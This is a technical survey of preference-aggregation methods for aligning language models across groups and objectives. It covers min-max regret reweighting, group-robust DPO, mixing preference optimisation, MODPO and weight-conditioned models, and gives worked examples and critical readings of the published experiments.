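Chidambaram and colleagues describe the exact method as a game between a policy and a set of group weights. Developers first sample responses from each group policy to estimate the left-hand term of the regret, which stays fixed. In every round, they sample responses from the current policy, score them under that policy and all K group policies, and estimate the regrets and the penalty. A gradient step then moves the policy to lower the weighted total, and a multiplicative update raises the weights of the groups with the largest losses. This method follows the objective closely, but it needs new responses throughout training and access to every group policy at each step.

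**Reweighting the annotators.** The lightweight version replaces the gradient step on the regrets with ordinary DPO on weighted data. Annotator i gets the weight

Σ_k w_k γ_ik,

where γ_ik is EM-DPO's estimate of the probability that the annotator belongs to group k. With group weights of 0.3 and 0.7, an annotator who is 85% likely to be in group 1 gets 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.36, and one who certainly belongs to group 2 gets 0.7. After a few hundred batches of training, the developers estimate the regrets and update the group weights. In the experiments each round took about 15 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, after roughly an hour of generating and scoring at the start, so 20 rounds would take about six hours.

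The algorithm starts with equal group weights. Since each annotator's γ values add up to one, every annotator has weight 1/K and the first round is ordinary DPO. A group's total influence is its weight w_k times its size, so larger groups have more influence at first. In the worked example, the weights would have to reach 0.3 and 0.7 to give both groups equal influence. The updates can reach those values only if they are large enough or there are enough of them.

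**Mixing the policies that already exist.** The third algorithm trains nothing. It looks for the best way of choosing at random among the K group policies, so that each response comes from policy k with some probability. The developers fill in a matrix with the regret of every group under every group policy. In the worked example, the policies always answer A and always answer C:

| | Policy 1 (always A) | Policy 2 (always C) |
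|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Group 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Extra row | 0 | 0 |

This is a zero-sum game in which one player chooses the mixing probabilities and the other chooses a row to make the regret as large as possible. The extra row replaces the positive part, because the second player can always choose it and get zero. Chidambaram and colleagues solve the game with optimistic Hedge, in which both players repeatedly shift probability towards choices that have done well, giving extra weight to the latest results. After T rounds the error is of order log(K) log(T)/T.

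The solution here is to use policy 1 with probability 2/3 and policy 2 with probability 1/3, which gives both groups a regret of 8/3, or about 2.67. Solving the full game gives a largest regret of 2. The mixture does worse because it only chooses between the two groups' policies, and neither ever gives the compromise answer, B.

### Does reweighting inherit the faults of pooling?

For any fixed set of group weights, the policy with the smallest weighted regret is the one with the highest weighted average reward. Fitting DPO to reweighted pooled data generally produces a different policy, because pooled DPO ranks responses by Borda count, as *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows. The lightweight version's policy step therefore generally doesn't minimise regret for its current weights.

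Its updates can partly make up for this because they calculate regrets from the separate group policies, not from the pooled fit. In the worked example, A and B should tie when the groups have equal influence, but the pooled fit puts B clearly first, with an average win rate of 57% against 50% for A. Without a penalty, the policy would always answer B, so group 1 would have the larger regret and the updates would raise group 1's weight. When group 1's influence reaches about 0.56, the pooled fit ranks A and B equally, and the policy can then randomise between them in the right proportion.

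With more than one prompt, a single set of group weights can't always correct every error. Suppose there are two prompts with two responses each. On prompt 1, group 1 prefers the first response by 3 and group 2 prefers the second by 6. On prompt 2, the gaps are 0.5 and 0.6 in the same directions. The min-max regret policy randomises on prompt 1 and gives the first response on prompt 2, so each group's total regret is 2.2. The pooled fit can't do both, because it randomises on prompt 1 only if group 1's weight is 0.524 and gives the first response on prompt 2 only if that weight is above 0.543. Under the pooled fit, the larger of the two groups' total regrets is therefore at least 2.33.

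So the lightweight version has the same faults as pooling, but in a milder form, with a loss of about 6% in this case. The loss would be larger where the strength of people's preferences varies more from prompt to prompt, and the algorithm gives no bound on it. The full game avoids the problem by training on the groups' implicit rewards.

### Measured regrets

Chidambaram and colleagues tested only the lightweight version, on the same two simulated datasets as EM-DPO. They compared it with ordinary DPO and with a mixture that uses each group policy equally often. The regrets of the four groups that EM-DPO inferred were:

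| Dataset and method | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA, MMRA | 0 | 0 | 1.73 | 0 | 1.73 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, ordinary DPO | 0.78 | 0 | 3.18 | 0 | 3.18 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, equal mixture | 2.84 | 2.61 | 3.54 | 0 | 3.54 |
| MPI, MMRA | 0 | 3.44 | 0 | 1.74 | 3.44 |
| MPI, ordinary DPO | 0 | 4.14 | 0 | 1.46 | 4.14 |
| MPI, equal mixture | 5.98 | 6.26 | 4.44 | 4.80 | 6.26 |

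Compared with ordinary DPO, MMRA lowers the largest regret by 46% on GlobalOpinionQA and by 17% on MPI. The paper's claim that MMRA almost halves the regrets on MPI is true only in comparison with the equal mixture. A person picks the better response 96% of the time when the reward gap is 3.18 and 85% of the time when it is 1.73, so a regret of 1.73 is still substantial.

The min-max rule probably accounts for little of the improvement. The listed step size for the group weights is 0.01. In the algorithm as printed, each new weight depends only on the latest regret. A regret of 3.18 would then raise a group's weight by about 3% relative to a group with zero regret, so the training data would have almost the same weights as in ordinary DPO. If the updates instead build up over the 20 rounds, the first group's weight could reach about 1.9 times the second's.

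MMRA may also have had more training than ordinary DPO. Its settings specify 20 rounds of 250 batches of 32 comparisons, or 160,000 comparisons. The EM-DPO settings specify one pass over the GlobalOpinionQA data, which is 48,000 comparisons. If ordinary DPO also had one pass, MMRA had more than three times as much training. Longer training usually takes a policy further from the reference model, and regret leaves out the penalty for that. The many zeros in the table are consistent with this. Ordinary DPO has no regret for two of the four groups on each dataset, so a single pooled policy earns at least as much of their implicit reward as the policies trained specially for them. A comparison at equal KL divergence and with equal training would show how much of the gain comes from the weights.

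The regrets also measure loss relative to EM-DPO's own policies. On MPI those policies predicted the simulated users' choices only about 60% of the time, and the four inferred groups can't match the three personalities one to one. The researchers wrote the true rewards for MPI, so they could have run a stronger test by calculating each personality's true regret.

### Known groups and the worst loss

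When developers know who belongs to which group, they can build the protection into training from the start. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues do this in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024). (They call the method GRPO, but it has nothing to do with the better-known reinforcement learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation.) They add the group's label g to the prompt, so the reward becomes r(x, g, y), and minimise the largest DPO loss over the groups:

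min over π, max over g, of L_DPO(π; comparisons from group g).

During training, groups with higher losses get larger weights, which scale the gradient updates. Ramesh and colleagues prove convergence for certain losses and a simplified class of policies. They report better results for the worst-performing groups and smaller differences in loss between groups, on synthetic data and real opinion data.

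This method addresses a different problem from MMRA's. A model that sees the label can answer A for group 1 and C for group 2, so the groups in the worked example no longer have to compromise. But training may still fit one group less well than another if it has less data or its preferences are harder to learn. The method suits a service that knows each user's group, whereas MMRA is for one that doesn't.

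Minimising the largest loss also has a weakness similar to the arbitrary zero in max-min reward. People's choices are noisy, so even a perfect model has some loss, and the amount differs between groups. If people compare the three pairs in the worked example equally often, the lowest possible average loss is 0.08 for group 1 and 0.29 for group 2, whose members find B and C hard to tell apart. Even after the model has learned both groups perfectly, the method still puts its weight on group 2, whose loss can't fall any further. Subtracting each group's lowest possible loss would fix this by turning the loss into a kind of regret, but developers would first have to estimate that minimum.

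Robustness can also mean protection against a change in the population. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) deals with users whose preferences differ from those in the training data, for instance because they live in another region or because cultural trends have changed. Its worst case is a shifted distribution of preferences rather than a particular group.

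### Mixing policies by multiplication

Mixing preference optimisation (*MPO*; Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) merges finished policies without training the models further, as the third MMRA algorithm does, but it multiplies their probabilities where MMRA averages them. It starts from max-min reward. Because each reward's zero point is arbitrary, MPO normalises each reward by subtracting β log E[exp(r_k/β)], where the expectation is over responses from the reference model. This leaves the implicit reward, β log(π_k/π_SFT), which amounts to setting the unknown constant for every prompt to zero.

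After this step the rule is no longer max-min reward in the original sense. The normalised reward minus the KL penalty simplifies:

E_π[β log(π_k/π_SFT)] − β KL(π ‖ π_SFT) = −β KL(π ‖ π_k).

MPO therefore picks the policy whose largest divergence from any group's policy is smallest. The quantity β KL(π ‖ π_k) is exactly what group k loses on its own penalised objective when π replaces π_k, so MPO also minimises the largest regret, with the penalty included. If we ignore the positive part, the objective of Chidambaram and colleagues differs from MPO's by one constant per group, β KL(π_k ‖ π_SFT), which is larger for groups whose own policies have moved further from the reference model.

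Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy has the form

π(y|x) ∝ Π_k π_k(y|x)^(λ_k),

where the weights λ_k are non-negative and sum to one. Finding the policy then only takes a search over K numbers. The researchers sample responses from the reference model and adjust the weights step by step until the normalising constant of the product is as small as possible, on average over the prompts.

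Multiplying the groups' policies can give a compromise answer more probability than averaging them can. In the worked example with β = 1 and a uniform reference model, B has a probability of 5% under group 1's policy and 27% under group 2's, so no weighted average of the two can put it above 27%. MPO's product, with a weight of 0.45 on group 1, gives A 38%, B 52% and C 10%. The solution to the full regret game is also a product in this case, with a weight of 0.48, and gives A 44%, B 49% and C 7%. Wang and colleagues complain that earlier work, including that of Chidambaram and colleagues, mixes models linearly without a theoretical justification. The example supports this criticism for policies trained with a KL penalty.

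In the larger of two experiments, Qwen 2.5-7B was trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared each method's answers with the reference model's. The table gives each method's lowest win rate across the three objectives. Reward Soups, a baseline, combines three models, each trained for one objective, with equal weights.

| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% |
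| Reward Soups | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6% | 46.1% |

MPO comes first at both settings, but at β = 0.1 it leads by only 1.5 points, and every method loses to the reference model on at least one objective. MaxMin-RLHF used ready-made reward models while MPO used policies trained with DPO, so the comparison between them reflects more than the way of merging. At β = 0.5, all three policies contributed, since removing any one of them pushed the corresponding reward below the reference model's level. At β = 0.1, the humour policy received a weight of almost zero because the harmlessness policy already scored well on humour.

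Generating a response with MPO requires keeping all K models in memory. Sampling exactly from their product would require summing over every possible text, and multiplying the models' probabilities one token at a time is only an approximation. The experiments also required knowing which preference each comparison expressed. Wang and colleagues name handling unobserved preferences as the next step, and EM-DPO's group policies would be a natural input to MPO for this.

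## MODPO: training a model for a chosen weighting of objectives

Multi-objective DPO (MODPO) lets its users decide how much each objective should count and trains a policy for that weighting, whereas min-max regret and max-min reward settle conflicts between groups by a fixed rule. Zhou and colleagues released the method in 2023 and published it in August 2024 in the Findings of the ACL, a computational linguistics venue. They wanted to do what multi-objective RLHF already did, but with DPO's training, which is more stable and takes less compute.

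### The objective it shares with multi-objective RLHF

Multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF) trains one reward model per objective, for example one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. It then picks a weight vector w, adds the rewards up and runs ordinary reinforcement learning on the total. The policy maximises

E[w_1 r_1(x, y) + … + w_n r_n(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_SFT).

The weighted addition is called linear scalarisation. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trace it to multi-objective optimisation, a field much older than language models. Once the rewards are combined, the objective is the same as in standard RLHF.

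When a policy maximises a weighted sum of objectives and every weight is positive, no other policy at the same distance from the reference model can improve one objective without losing on another, because such a policy would have a higher sum. Lee and colleagues note that this guarantee weakens when a weight is zero, since the policy may then do worse on that objective than it could have without losing on the others.

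The drawback is that each weight vector needs its own training run, and three objectives with weights in steps of 0.1 give 66 vectors. Zhou and colleagues add that reinforcement learning is unstable, and that conflicting rewards make it more so.

### The data

MODPO needs separate feedback for each objective. This feedback can be comparisons ("which answer is less harmful?") or judgements on single responses, such as marked factual errors. At least one objective must have comparisons, and the policy trains on these. The other objectives affect training only through reward models, which developers can train on different prompts or download, so nobody has to label every pair on every objective.

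MODPO still assumes one reward for everybody within each objective. If annotators disagree about what counts as harmful, MODPO pools their harmlessness labels, which has the faults of pooling described earlier.

### Deriving the loss

Let k be the objective with comparisons, and let its weight w_k be positive. The closed form behind DPO holds for any reward, including a weighted sum. If π_w is the best policy for the combined reward, then

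Σ_j w_j r_j(x, y) = β log(π_w(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

DPO would now look for comparisons that follow the combined reward, but there are none, because annotators judged one objective at a time. MODPO therefore solves the equation for the one reward that does have comparisons:

r_k(x, y) = (1/w_k) · [ β log(π_w(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)) − Σ_{j≠k} w_j r_j(x, y) + β log Z(x) ].

Comparisons on objective k follow the Bradley-Terry model with reward r_k, so the term with Z(x) cancels as it does in DPO. Write Δ for the log-ratio log(π_θ/π_SFT) of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Write m_j for the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score under the reward model for objective j. Maximum likelihood then gives the MODPO loss:

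L_MODPO = −E[ log σ( (βΔ − Σ_{j≠k} w_j m_j) / w_k ) ].

When all the weight is on objective k, this is the DPO loss. Otherwise, it differs from the DPO loss by dividing by w_k and including a margin, Σ w_j m_j / w_k, which measures how much the other objectives favour the preferred response. The change takes two extra lines in the published code.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that subtracting a margin doesn't restrict which preferences the policy can express. For any r_k, the best policy for the weighted sum of r_k and the other rewards satisfies the equation. MODPO and MORLHF therefore have the same optimum. As with DPO and RLHF, the equivalence applies only to the optimum, and it assumes that the reward models for the other objectives are right.

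### One pair, two objectives

Suppose β = 0.1 and helpfulness and harmlessness each have a weight of 0.5. Annotators compare two answers on helpfulness. The answer they tend to prefer is better by 1 on helpfulness and worse by 2 on harmlessness. Its combined advantage is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5,

so the optimal log-ratio gap Δ is −0.5/0.1 = −5. If the reference model finds both answers equally likely, the trained model gives the helpful one about 1/148 as often as the other. Ordinary DPO on the same helpfulness labels would aim for Δ = +10 and make the helpful answer some 22,000 times as likely. The MODPO policy has turned against the answer that its own training labels mark as preferred.

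The margin model contributes m = −2, so the expression inside σ is (0.1Δ + 1)/0.5 = 0.2Δ + 2. At the start of training Δ is 0, and the formula predicts that the helpful answer wins σ(2) = 88% of the comparisons. With a helpfulness gap of 1, it actually wins 73%. Each win pushes the helpful answer's probability up only weakly, because the formula already gave that result a high probability, and each loss pushes it down about seven times as hard. Δ therefore falls until the predicted win rate is 73%, which happens at Δ = −5.

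Real datasets usually have a single label for each pair. The loss for one label keeps falling as Δ rises, so training on that pair alone can't teach the policy to prefer the other answer. The policy has to learn this from similar pairs in which the more harmful answer was judged less helpful.

The result depends on the size of the margin model's scores as well as their order. If the harmlessness model put the gap at −1 instead of −2, the combined advantage would be zero and the policy would favour neither answer. At −0.5 the policy would favour the harmful answer, with Δ = +2.5, even though the harmlessness model had ranked the answers correctly.

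Small values of w_k can make the initial loss large. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.1 and harmlessness 0.9, the expression inside σ starts at 18 for this pair. If the label were reversed, the initial loss would be 18, compared with 0.69 in DPO. At w_k = 0 the loss is undefined. For their safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues avoided this by training the harmlessness reward as a DPO policy. Its implicit reward supplies the margin, and the policy serves as the model with all the weight on harmlessness.

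MODPO also works when no objective has comparisons. Developers can label pairs at random and treat the labels as an extra, meaningless objective, with every real objective in the margin. The best prediction for a random label is 50%, which requires βΔ to equal the weighted reward gap. The policy's implicit reward then matches the combined reward, and the random labels don't affect the optimum.

### The worked example as two objectives

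Read as two objectives, the rows of the three-response example score A, B and C at 10, 7 and 2 on objective 1 and at 0, 3 and 4 on objective 2. With weight w on objective 1 and 1 − w on objective 2, the combined rewards are 10w for A, 3 + 4w for B and 4 − 2w for C. Without a KL penalty, the best policy is:

| Weight on objective 1 | Best response | Rewards (objectives 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/6 | C | 2, 4 |
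| between 1/6 and 1/2 | B | 7, 3 |
| above 1/2 | A | 10, 0 |

A weight of 0.7 selects A with a combined reward of 7.0, just as average reward did for groups of 70% and 30%. The two also agree when a penalty is included. MODPO can reach the target that pooled training misses because each comparison in its data is labelled with the row it belongs to.

The table also shows that a weight is a poor description of what the model will do. Weights of 0.2 and 0.45 produce the same policy, while 0.49 and 0.51 produce very different ones. A KL penalty smooths the jump but doesn't remove it. With β = 1 and a uniform reference model, the share of A rises from 31% at a weight of 0.4 to 63% at 0.6. In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025) ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" is supposed to imply, and point out that users seldom state weights.

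Differences in units add to the difficulty. A reward fitted to comparisons is measured in log-odds, but a reward from an error detector has whatever scale its designers gave it. Doubling that scale has the same effect on the combined reward as doubling the objective's weight without rescaling the weights to sum to one.

So MODPO maximises an expected reward, as standard RLHF does, but with a different reward. The aggregation rule is implicit in w, which is an input to the method. Weights equal to the groups' shares give average reward. In this example, at β = 1, a weight of 0.48 gives the policy that minimises the largest regret. MODPO can train either policy equally well, but it provides no way to choose between them.

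### Can a weighted sum reach every trade-off?

Several later papers argue that fixed linear weights can't reach the whole Pareto front. According to *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), they provably miss the parts that curve inwards. Maximising a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight line across the plot of attainable rewards until it touches the last point, and a straight line can't touch the inside of a dent. *ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism.

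The problem arises in the example if B's rewards are changed to 5 and 2. B is still a reasonable compromise, because neither A nor C is better on both objectives, but no weight selects it. At a weight of 1/3, for instance, A and C both score 3.33 and B scores 3.

The missing compromise matters less if the policy can randomise. Giving A three times in eight and C the rest of the time yields average rewards of 5 and 2.5, which beats B. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) states that with randomised policies, the set of attainable average rewards is convex and linear weights can find every Pareto-optimal policy. With deterministic policies, they can miss some. Language models do randomise, so the objection is weak in theory for average rewards. It still has some force in practice because a network with limited capacity can't represent every mixture of policies, and its rewards are not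 a simple function of its parameters.

Gu and colleagues demonstrate the dent on a set of individual training responses that they selected to contain one. When they picked the responses with the highest weighted scores, none came from the dent. This is a problem for methods that select training data by a weighted score, but MODPO doesn't do this.

A better reason to want B is that a person who asks a dangerous question once may prefer a careful partial answer to a lottery between full compliance and refusal, even if the lottery has the higher average on both objectives. Expected reward can't reflect this preference unless the reward models already do.

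A different formula would treat B more kindly. *Projection Optimization* (2025) places linear weighting in a family of weighted p-norms,

(w_1 r_1^p + … + w_n r_n^p)^(1/p),

where p = 1 is the weighted sum of MORLHF. Smaller values of p penalise lopsided answers. Take the original example with equal weights. At p = 1, A and B tie at 5, while at p = ½ B scores 4.8 and A only 2.5. But with p = ½ the result depends on the arbitrary zero of each reward scale, so the formula fails the test that Shirali and colleagues use to defend averaging. MODPO's derivation also needs the linear rule, since the unknown β log Z(x) cancels only because the rewards are added.

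Agnihotri and colleagues replace weights with thresholds. Their method maximises one primary objective, subject to a minimum on each of the others. If we require an average reward of at least 2 on objective 2 in the original example, the best policy gives A a third of the time and B otherwise, for rewards of 8 and 2. (The example sets a minimum reward for simplicity, but their constraints apply to the probability of beating a baseline policy.) This is also the min-max regret policy. Without a KL penalty, no weight in MODPO singles out this policy, since at a weight of ½ every mixture of A and B is equally good. A minimum standard of safety is also easier to explain than a weight. However, the algorithm still uses weights, because it calculates a multiplier for each objective that has a threshold, and somebody still has to choose the thresholds.

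### Experiments on safety

Zhou and colleagues ran their first experiments on BeaverTails, a dataset of provocative prompts with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used 10,000 examples and started from a reproduction of Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters. For each method, they trained models with helpfulness weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and plotted each model's average helpfulness against its average harmlessness. One method outperforms another if its models are more helpful at the same level of harmlessness.

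Human labels don't come with true rewards, so the researchers also built a synthetic version of the test. Two public reward models, trained on the full BeaverTails data, relabelled all the pairs and later scored the trained policies. MODPO had four rivals:

- **MORLHF**, trained with PPO on the weighted sum of two learned rewards.
- **DPO soups**, which trains one DPO model per objective and averages their parameters in proportion to the weights.
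- **DPO loss weighting**, which trains one model on both datasets with a weighted sum of the two DPO losses.
- **Best-of-n**, which doesn't train a policy but samples 64 or 128 answers and returns the one with the highest combined reward.

MODPO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's at both β = 0.1 and β = 0.5. MODPO tended to do better on helpfulness, and MORLHF was slightly ahead on harmlessness. The researchers suggest that harmlessness is easy to learn through reinforcement learning because refusing to answer is enough. MODPO's lead was larger at β = 0.5, but its policies had also moved somewhat further from the reference model, which may account for part of that lead.

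MODPO consistently beat both of the other DPO variants. Zhou and colleagues attribute its advantage over loss weighting partly to the difficulty of learning from two noisy datasets at once. A more basic reason is that loss weighting averages the choice probabilities, while MODPO averages the rewards. For the pair with reward gaps of 1 and −2, equal loss weights give a predicted probability of (0.731 + 0.119)/2 = 0.425 and a Δ of −3 instead of MODPO's −5. Loss weighting can even get the sign of Δ wrong, as pooled training did in the 60/40 population.

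DPO soups averages the two models' parameters, which approximates averaging their log-probabilities for whole responses. Averaging the log-probabilities would give the optimal policy, apart from normalisation, because it amounts to the weighted product of policies that MPO uses.

With the real human labels, the researchers measured how often each policy's answers beat those of the starting model. GPT-4 judged harmlessness, but GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness because rating how well an answer serves a dangerous request violated GPT-4's content policy. MODPO again had the better front.

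The comparison calls for some caution. Zhou and colleagues tested the models every tenth of an epoch and plotted only the results that lay on a front. In the synthetic test, they used the test data for these plots, so the fronts favour checkpoints that scored well by chance as well as those that were better. MORLHF's reward models were single linear layers on top of the starting model's representations, while MODPO's margin came from a fully trained policy. This could have favoured MODPO, but a version of MODPO with a linear margin model performed about as well.

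The sample answers varied with the weight on helpfulness. Asked for the home address of the US Secretary of State, the model with all the weight on helpfulness produced one. The model with a helpfulness weight of 0.4 gave an office address instead, and the model with a weight of 0.1 declined. Asked for lessons in selling drugs, the model with a weight of 0.4 first refused but then offered advice, which the researchers call harmful. A weighted sum allows this because enough helpfulness can offset any amount of harm.

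### Experiments on long answers

The second task was answering questions using Wikipedia passages. The dataset, QA-Feedback, contains overall preferences between answers and separate marks for irrelevant, false and missing information. The researchers paired the overall preference with each of the three error types in turn. They computed the margin with public reward models, two of which give +1 or −1 to each part of a sentence. They set the weight on overall preference to 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1.

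MODPO beat MORLHF in all three pairings at a similar distance from the starting model. The lead was clearest for relevance and factual accuracy, and the researchers suspect that the abrupt +1 and −1 scores make reinforcement learning noisier. In a test with three objectives, MODPO's fronts again lay beyond those of MORLHF.

These results are weaker evidence than the safety results. The reward models that scored the answers were also used in training, so the test measures which method better optimises those scores, not which one people would prefer. When overall preference had a low weight, some models learned to avoid errors by copying passages from the source. Copying raises both factual accuracy and completeness, so the researchers replaced completeness with overall preference in one of the three-objective tests.

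The clearest advantage is the cost of training. In GPU hours per model, Zhou and colleagues report:

| | MODPO | MORLHF | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4.0 | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| Long answers | 9.4 | 34.0 | 3.6 |

Six safety models would therefore take about 24 hours with MODPO and 83 with MORLHF. Each weight vector still needs its own model, so the total time grows with the number of vectors. Later methods avoid this by training one model that takes the weights as an input. Gu and colleagues found a similar advantage over MORLHF in their own comparison, where five models took 514 GPU hours with MODPO and 2,273 with MORLHF, although newer methods beat both.

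### Who chooses the objectives

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they used only automatic judges, tried at most three objectives, and didn't test conversations of several turns or mathematical reasoning. They also note that people's real preferences may not be weighted sums of separate qualities. Someone who cares about style only when the facts are right, for example, has no fixed weight on style. This last limit is the most serious, because more experiments of the same kind wouldn't remove it.

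Another objection, from Chidambaram and colleagues, is that developers must fix the objectives before collecting any data. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) consider this a mild requirement in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, since an engineer only has to know which criteria matter, such as speed and safety for a self-driving car. That seems fair for a car, but less fair for an answer about religion or family.

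MODPO slightly weakens the objection. Developers can add a missing objective later by training a reward model for it and including it in the margin, without collecting new comparisons for the existing objectives. But they have to notice that the objective is missing, and then retrain the policy for every weight vector.

Drago and colleagues study a method that doesn't need separate labels for each objective. Annotators compare two options and may answer that they are incomparable, meaning that each is better in some respect. These answers show where objectives conflict. But the method still needs the number of objectives as an input, and inferring the smallest number that explains a set of such judgements is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Allowing incomparable answers also makes the model harder to fit. With two or more objectives, no choice model that treats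 incomparability sensibly has a convex loss, so training can settle on a solution that isn't the best one. MODPO avoids this difficulty by using separate labels for each objective, which requires deciding beforehand which objectives people can disagree about.

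## One model that accepts the weights as an input

MODPO needs a separate training run and a separate stored model for every weight vector. Later methods use one set of parameters for all weightings, so a user can state the weights along with the question. But a single network then has to learn many policies, and its developers have to decide which weightings to train it on.

### Merged models and target scores

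An early answer was to merge models after training. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, fine-tuned one copy of a model per objective with reinforcement learning, starting every copy from the same point. For a weight vector w, they averaged the copies' parameters:

θ(w) = w_1 θ_1 + … + w_n θ_n.

DPO soups, which MODPO beat in its safety tests, does the same with copies trained by DPO. Averaging the parameters of two nonlinear networks might not produce a network that works. Rame and colleagues adopt the working hypothesis that the merged model scores at least the weighted average of the separate models' scores on every objective. They prove an approximate version for a simplified case that is plausible when fine-tuning moves the parameters only slightly. The hypothesis fails for networks trained from scratch.

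In tests on LLaMA-7B, merging performed about as well as training a separate model for each weighting, and it needed only two training runs per task. The tests measured the area between each method's front and an ideal point, where smaller is better. Merging scored 0.367 on news summaries and 1.176 on summaries of Reddit posts, while training separate models scored 0.340 and 1.186. *Personalized Soups* (Jang and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to personal preferences such as the style of an answer.

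Merging still produces a new set of parameters for each weight vector, each of which must be stored. Rewards-in-Context (Yang and colleagues, 2024) needs only one model. It scores answers with reward models, writes the scores into the prompt and fine-tunes the language model to produce the answer that earned them. When the model is in use, a formula converts the user's weights into target scores. Lee and colleagues tested how well Rewards-in-Context and several other methods generalise by re-scoring their answers with reward models that none of the methods had used in training. The Pareto front of Rewards-in-Context fell well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning, probably because it had fitted its own reward models rather than the qualities they were supposed to measure.

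### Multi-Objective Control

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, train a single policy with PPO and call the method Multi-Objective Control (MOC). They give the model the weights as text, putting a marker for each objective, followed by its weight, before every prompt. During training, each prompt comes with one of eleven weight vectors, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1.

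The policy maximises

c_1 Σ_k w_k J_k(π) − c_2 max(0, MSE(R, w) − φ),

where J_k is the usual RLHF objective for reward k, R is the list of average rewards under weights w, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the two lists. The coefficients c_1 and c_2 are non-negative and add up to one. The first term is the weighted sum from multi-objective RLHF. The second penalises the policy when its rewards differ from the weights by more than a tolerance φ, set to 0.1. To put rewards and weights on one scale, He and colleagues shift and rescale each reward so that its running average is 1 and a value two standard deviations lower is 0.

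The coefficients change during training. At each step, the algorithm looks for the shortest combination of the two terms' gradients. If its length isn't zero, this combination improves both terms. Calculating every gradient separately would take a lot of computation, so the algorithm minimises an upper bound that needs only the rewards and PPO's own estimates. Training then needs about the same computing resources as RLHF with one objective, and a 7-billion-parameter model fits on a single 48 GB graphics card.

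The penalty makes each weight a target for its reward, which it isn't in MODPO. Suppose the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and both rewards are at their running average of 1. The mean squared difference is (0.04 + 0.64)/2 = 0.34, so the penalty applies. Objective k then has an effective weight of c_1 w_k − c_2 (R_k − w_k). If the two rewards' gradients are perpendicular and equally long, the smallest-length rule gives c_1 = c_2 = ½, and the effective weights are +0.3 and −0.3. The negative weight trains the model to lower the second reward, which a weighted sum would never do. He and colleagues say that higher rewards aren't always better, because the aim is to match what the user asked for. That argument is reasonable for humour but hard to defend for harmlessness.

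MOC was tested on Llama-2-7B with two pairs of objectives. The table gives each method's hypervolume and Kendall's tau. Hypervolume is the area of outcomes that the method's policies match or beat. Kendall's tau is 1 when the policies' trade-offs are in the same order as the weights.

| | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness | Kendall's tau on the two pairs |
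|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 14.18 | 10.22 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.69 | 9.26 | 0.78, 0.91 |
| Multi-objective RLHF | 6.77 | 9.05 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Rewarded Soups | 6.10 | 8.91 | 1.00, 0.96 |

The claim that MOC outperforms every baseline at following the weights is wrong, because multi-objective RLHF ties with it. But multi-objective RLHF had only five weight vectors, which makes a perfect order easier to achieve and a large hypervolume harder. Rewards-in-Context and Rewarded Soups had the same eleven vectors as MOC, so the number of points alone cannot explain MOC's lead over them on humour and helpfulness.

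The comparison with MODPO is much weaker. He et al. report a hypervolume of 3.75 for MODPO, but they trained it only at equal weights, so they are comparing one policy with eleven.

Control was looser with three objectives, where Kendall's tau averaged 0.66 for MOC and 0.33 for Rewards-in-Context. With two objectives, MOC's ordering was also perfect on weight vectors it had not trained on. These vectors all lay between trained ones, so this tested interpolation, as the researchers acknowledge.

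They also removed each term of the objective in turn, using Qwen2.5-7B. The full objective gave a hypervolume of 10.9 and a tau of 0.96. Without the penalty, these fell to 6.3 and 0.56, so writing the weights into the prompt and rewarding the weighted sum gave only rough control. With the penalty alone, they fell to 1.9 and 0.02, which is odd because the penalty was meant to provide control.

Reward models scored all of these results, with no human judges. In one sample, a user asks how to get close to a crocodile without being snapped at. The model recommends a really big hat when all the weight is on humour, and suggests approaching slowly or throwing food when all the weight is on helpfulness, although that advice is not very helpful.

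### Which weights to practise on

A model that accepts weights has to see examples of them in training, and the usual objective is the average return over some fixed distribution p of weight vectors:

maximise E_{w∼p}[ Σ_k w_k R_k(π_w) ],

where π_w is the policy that the model follows when given w. If one network could be the best possible policy for every w at once, the choice of p would hardly matter. Real networks share parameters and have limited training, so an improvement for common weightings can come at the expense of rare ones. Suppose a change raises the return by 1 for 90% of the sampled weight vectors and lowers it by 1 for the rest. The average rises by 0.8, so training makes the change, even if the neglected 10% were already the worst served. Lee and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the neglected region has a probability below one half. It is the minority's complaint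 about average reward again, with weightings in place of groups.

Developers don't know in advance which weightings are difficult, so they don't know which ones to sample more often. Lee and colleagues tried several Dirichlet distributions, which generate lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. The parameters α determine whether most samples are near equal weights or near the extremes. Of three fixed settings of α, the one concentrated on equal weights did best when the two objectives were harmlessness and helpfulness, but worst when they were humour and helpfulness.

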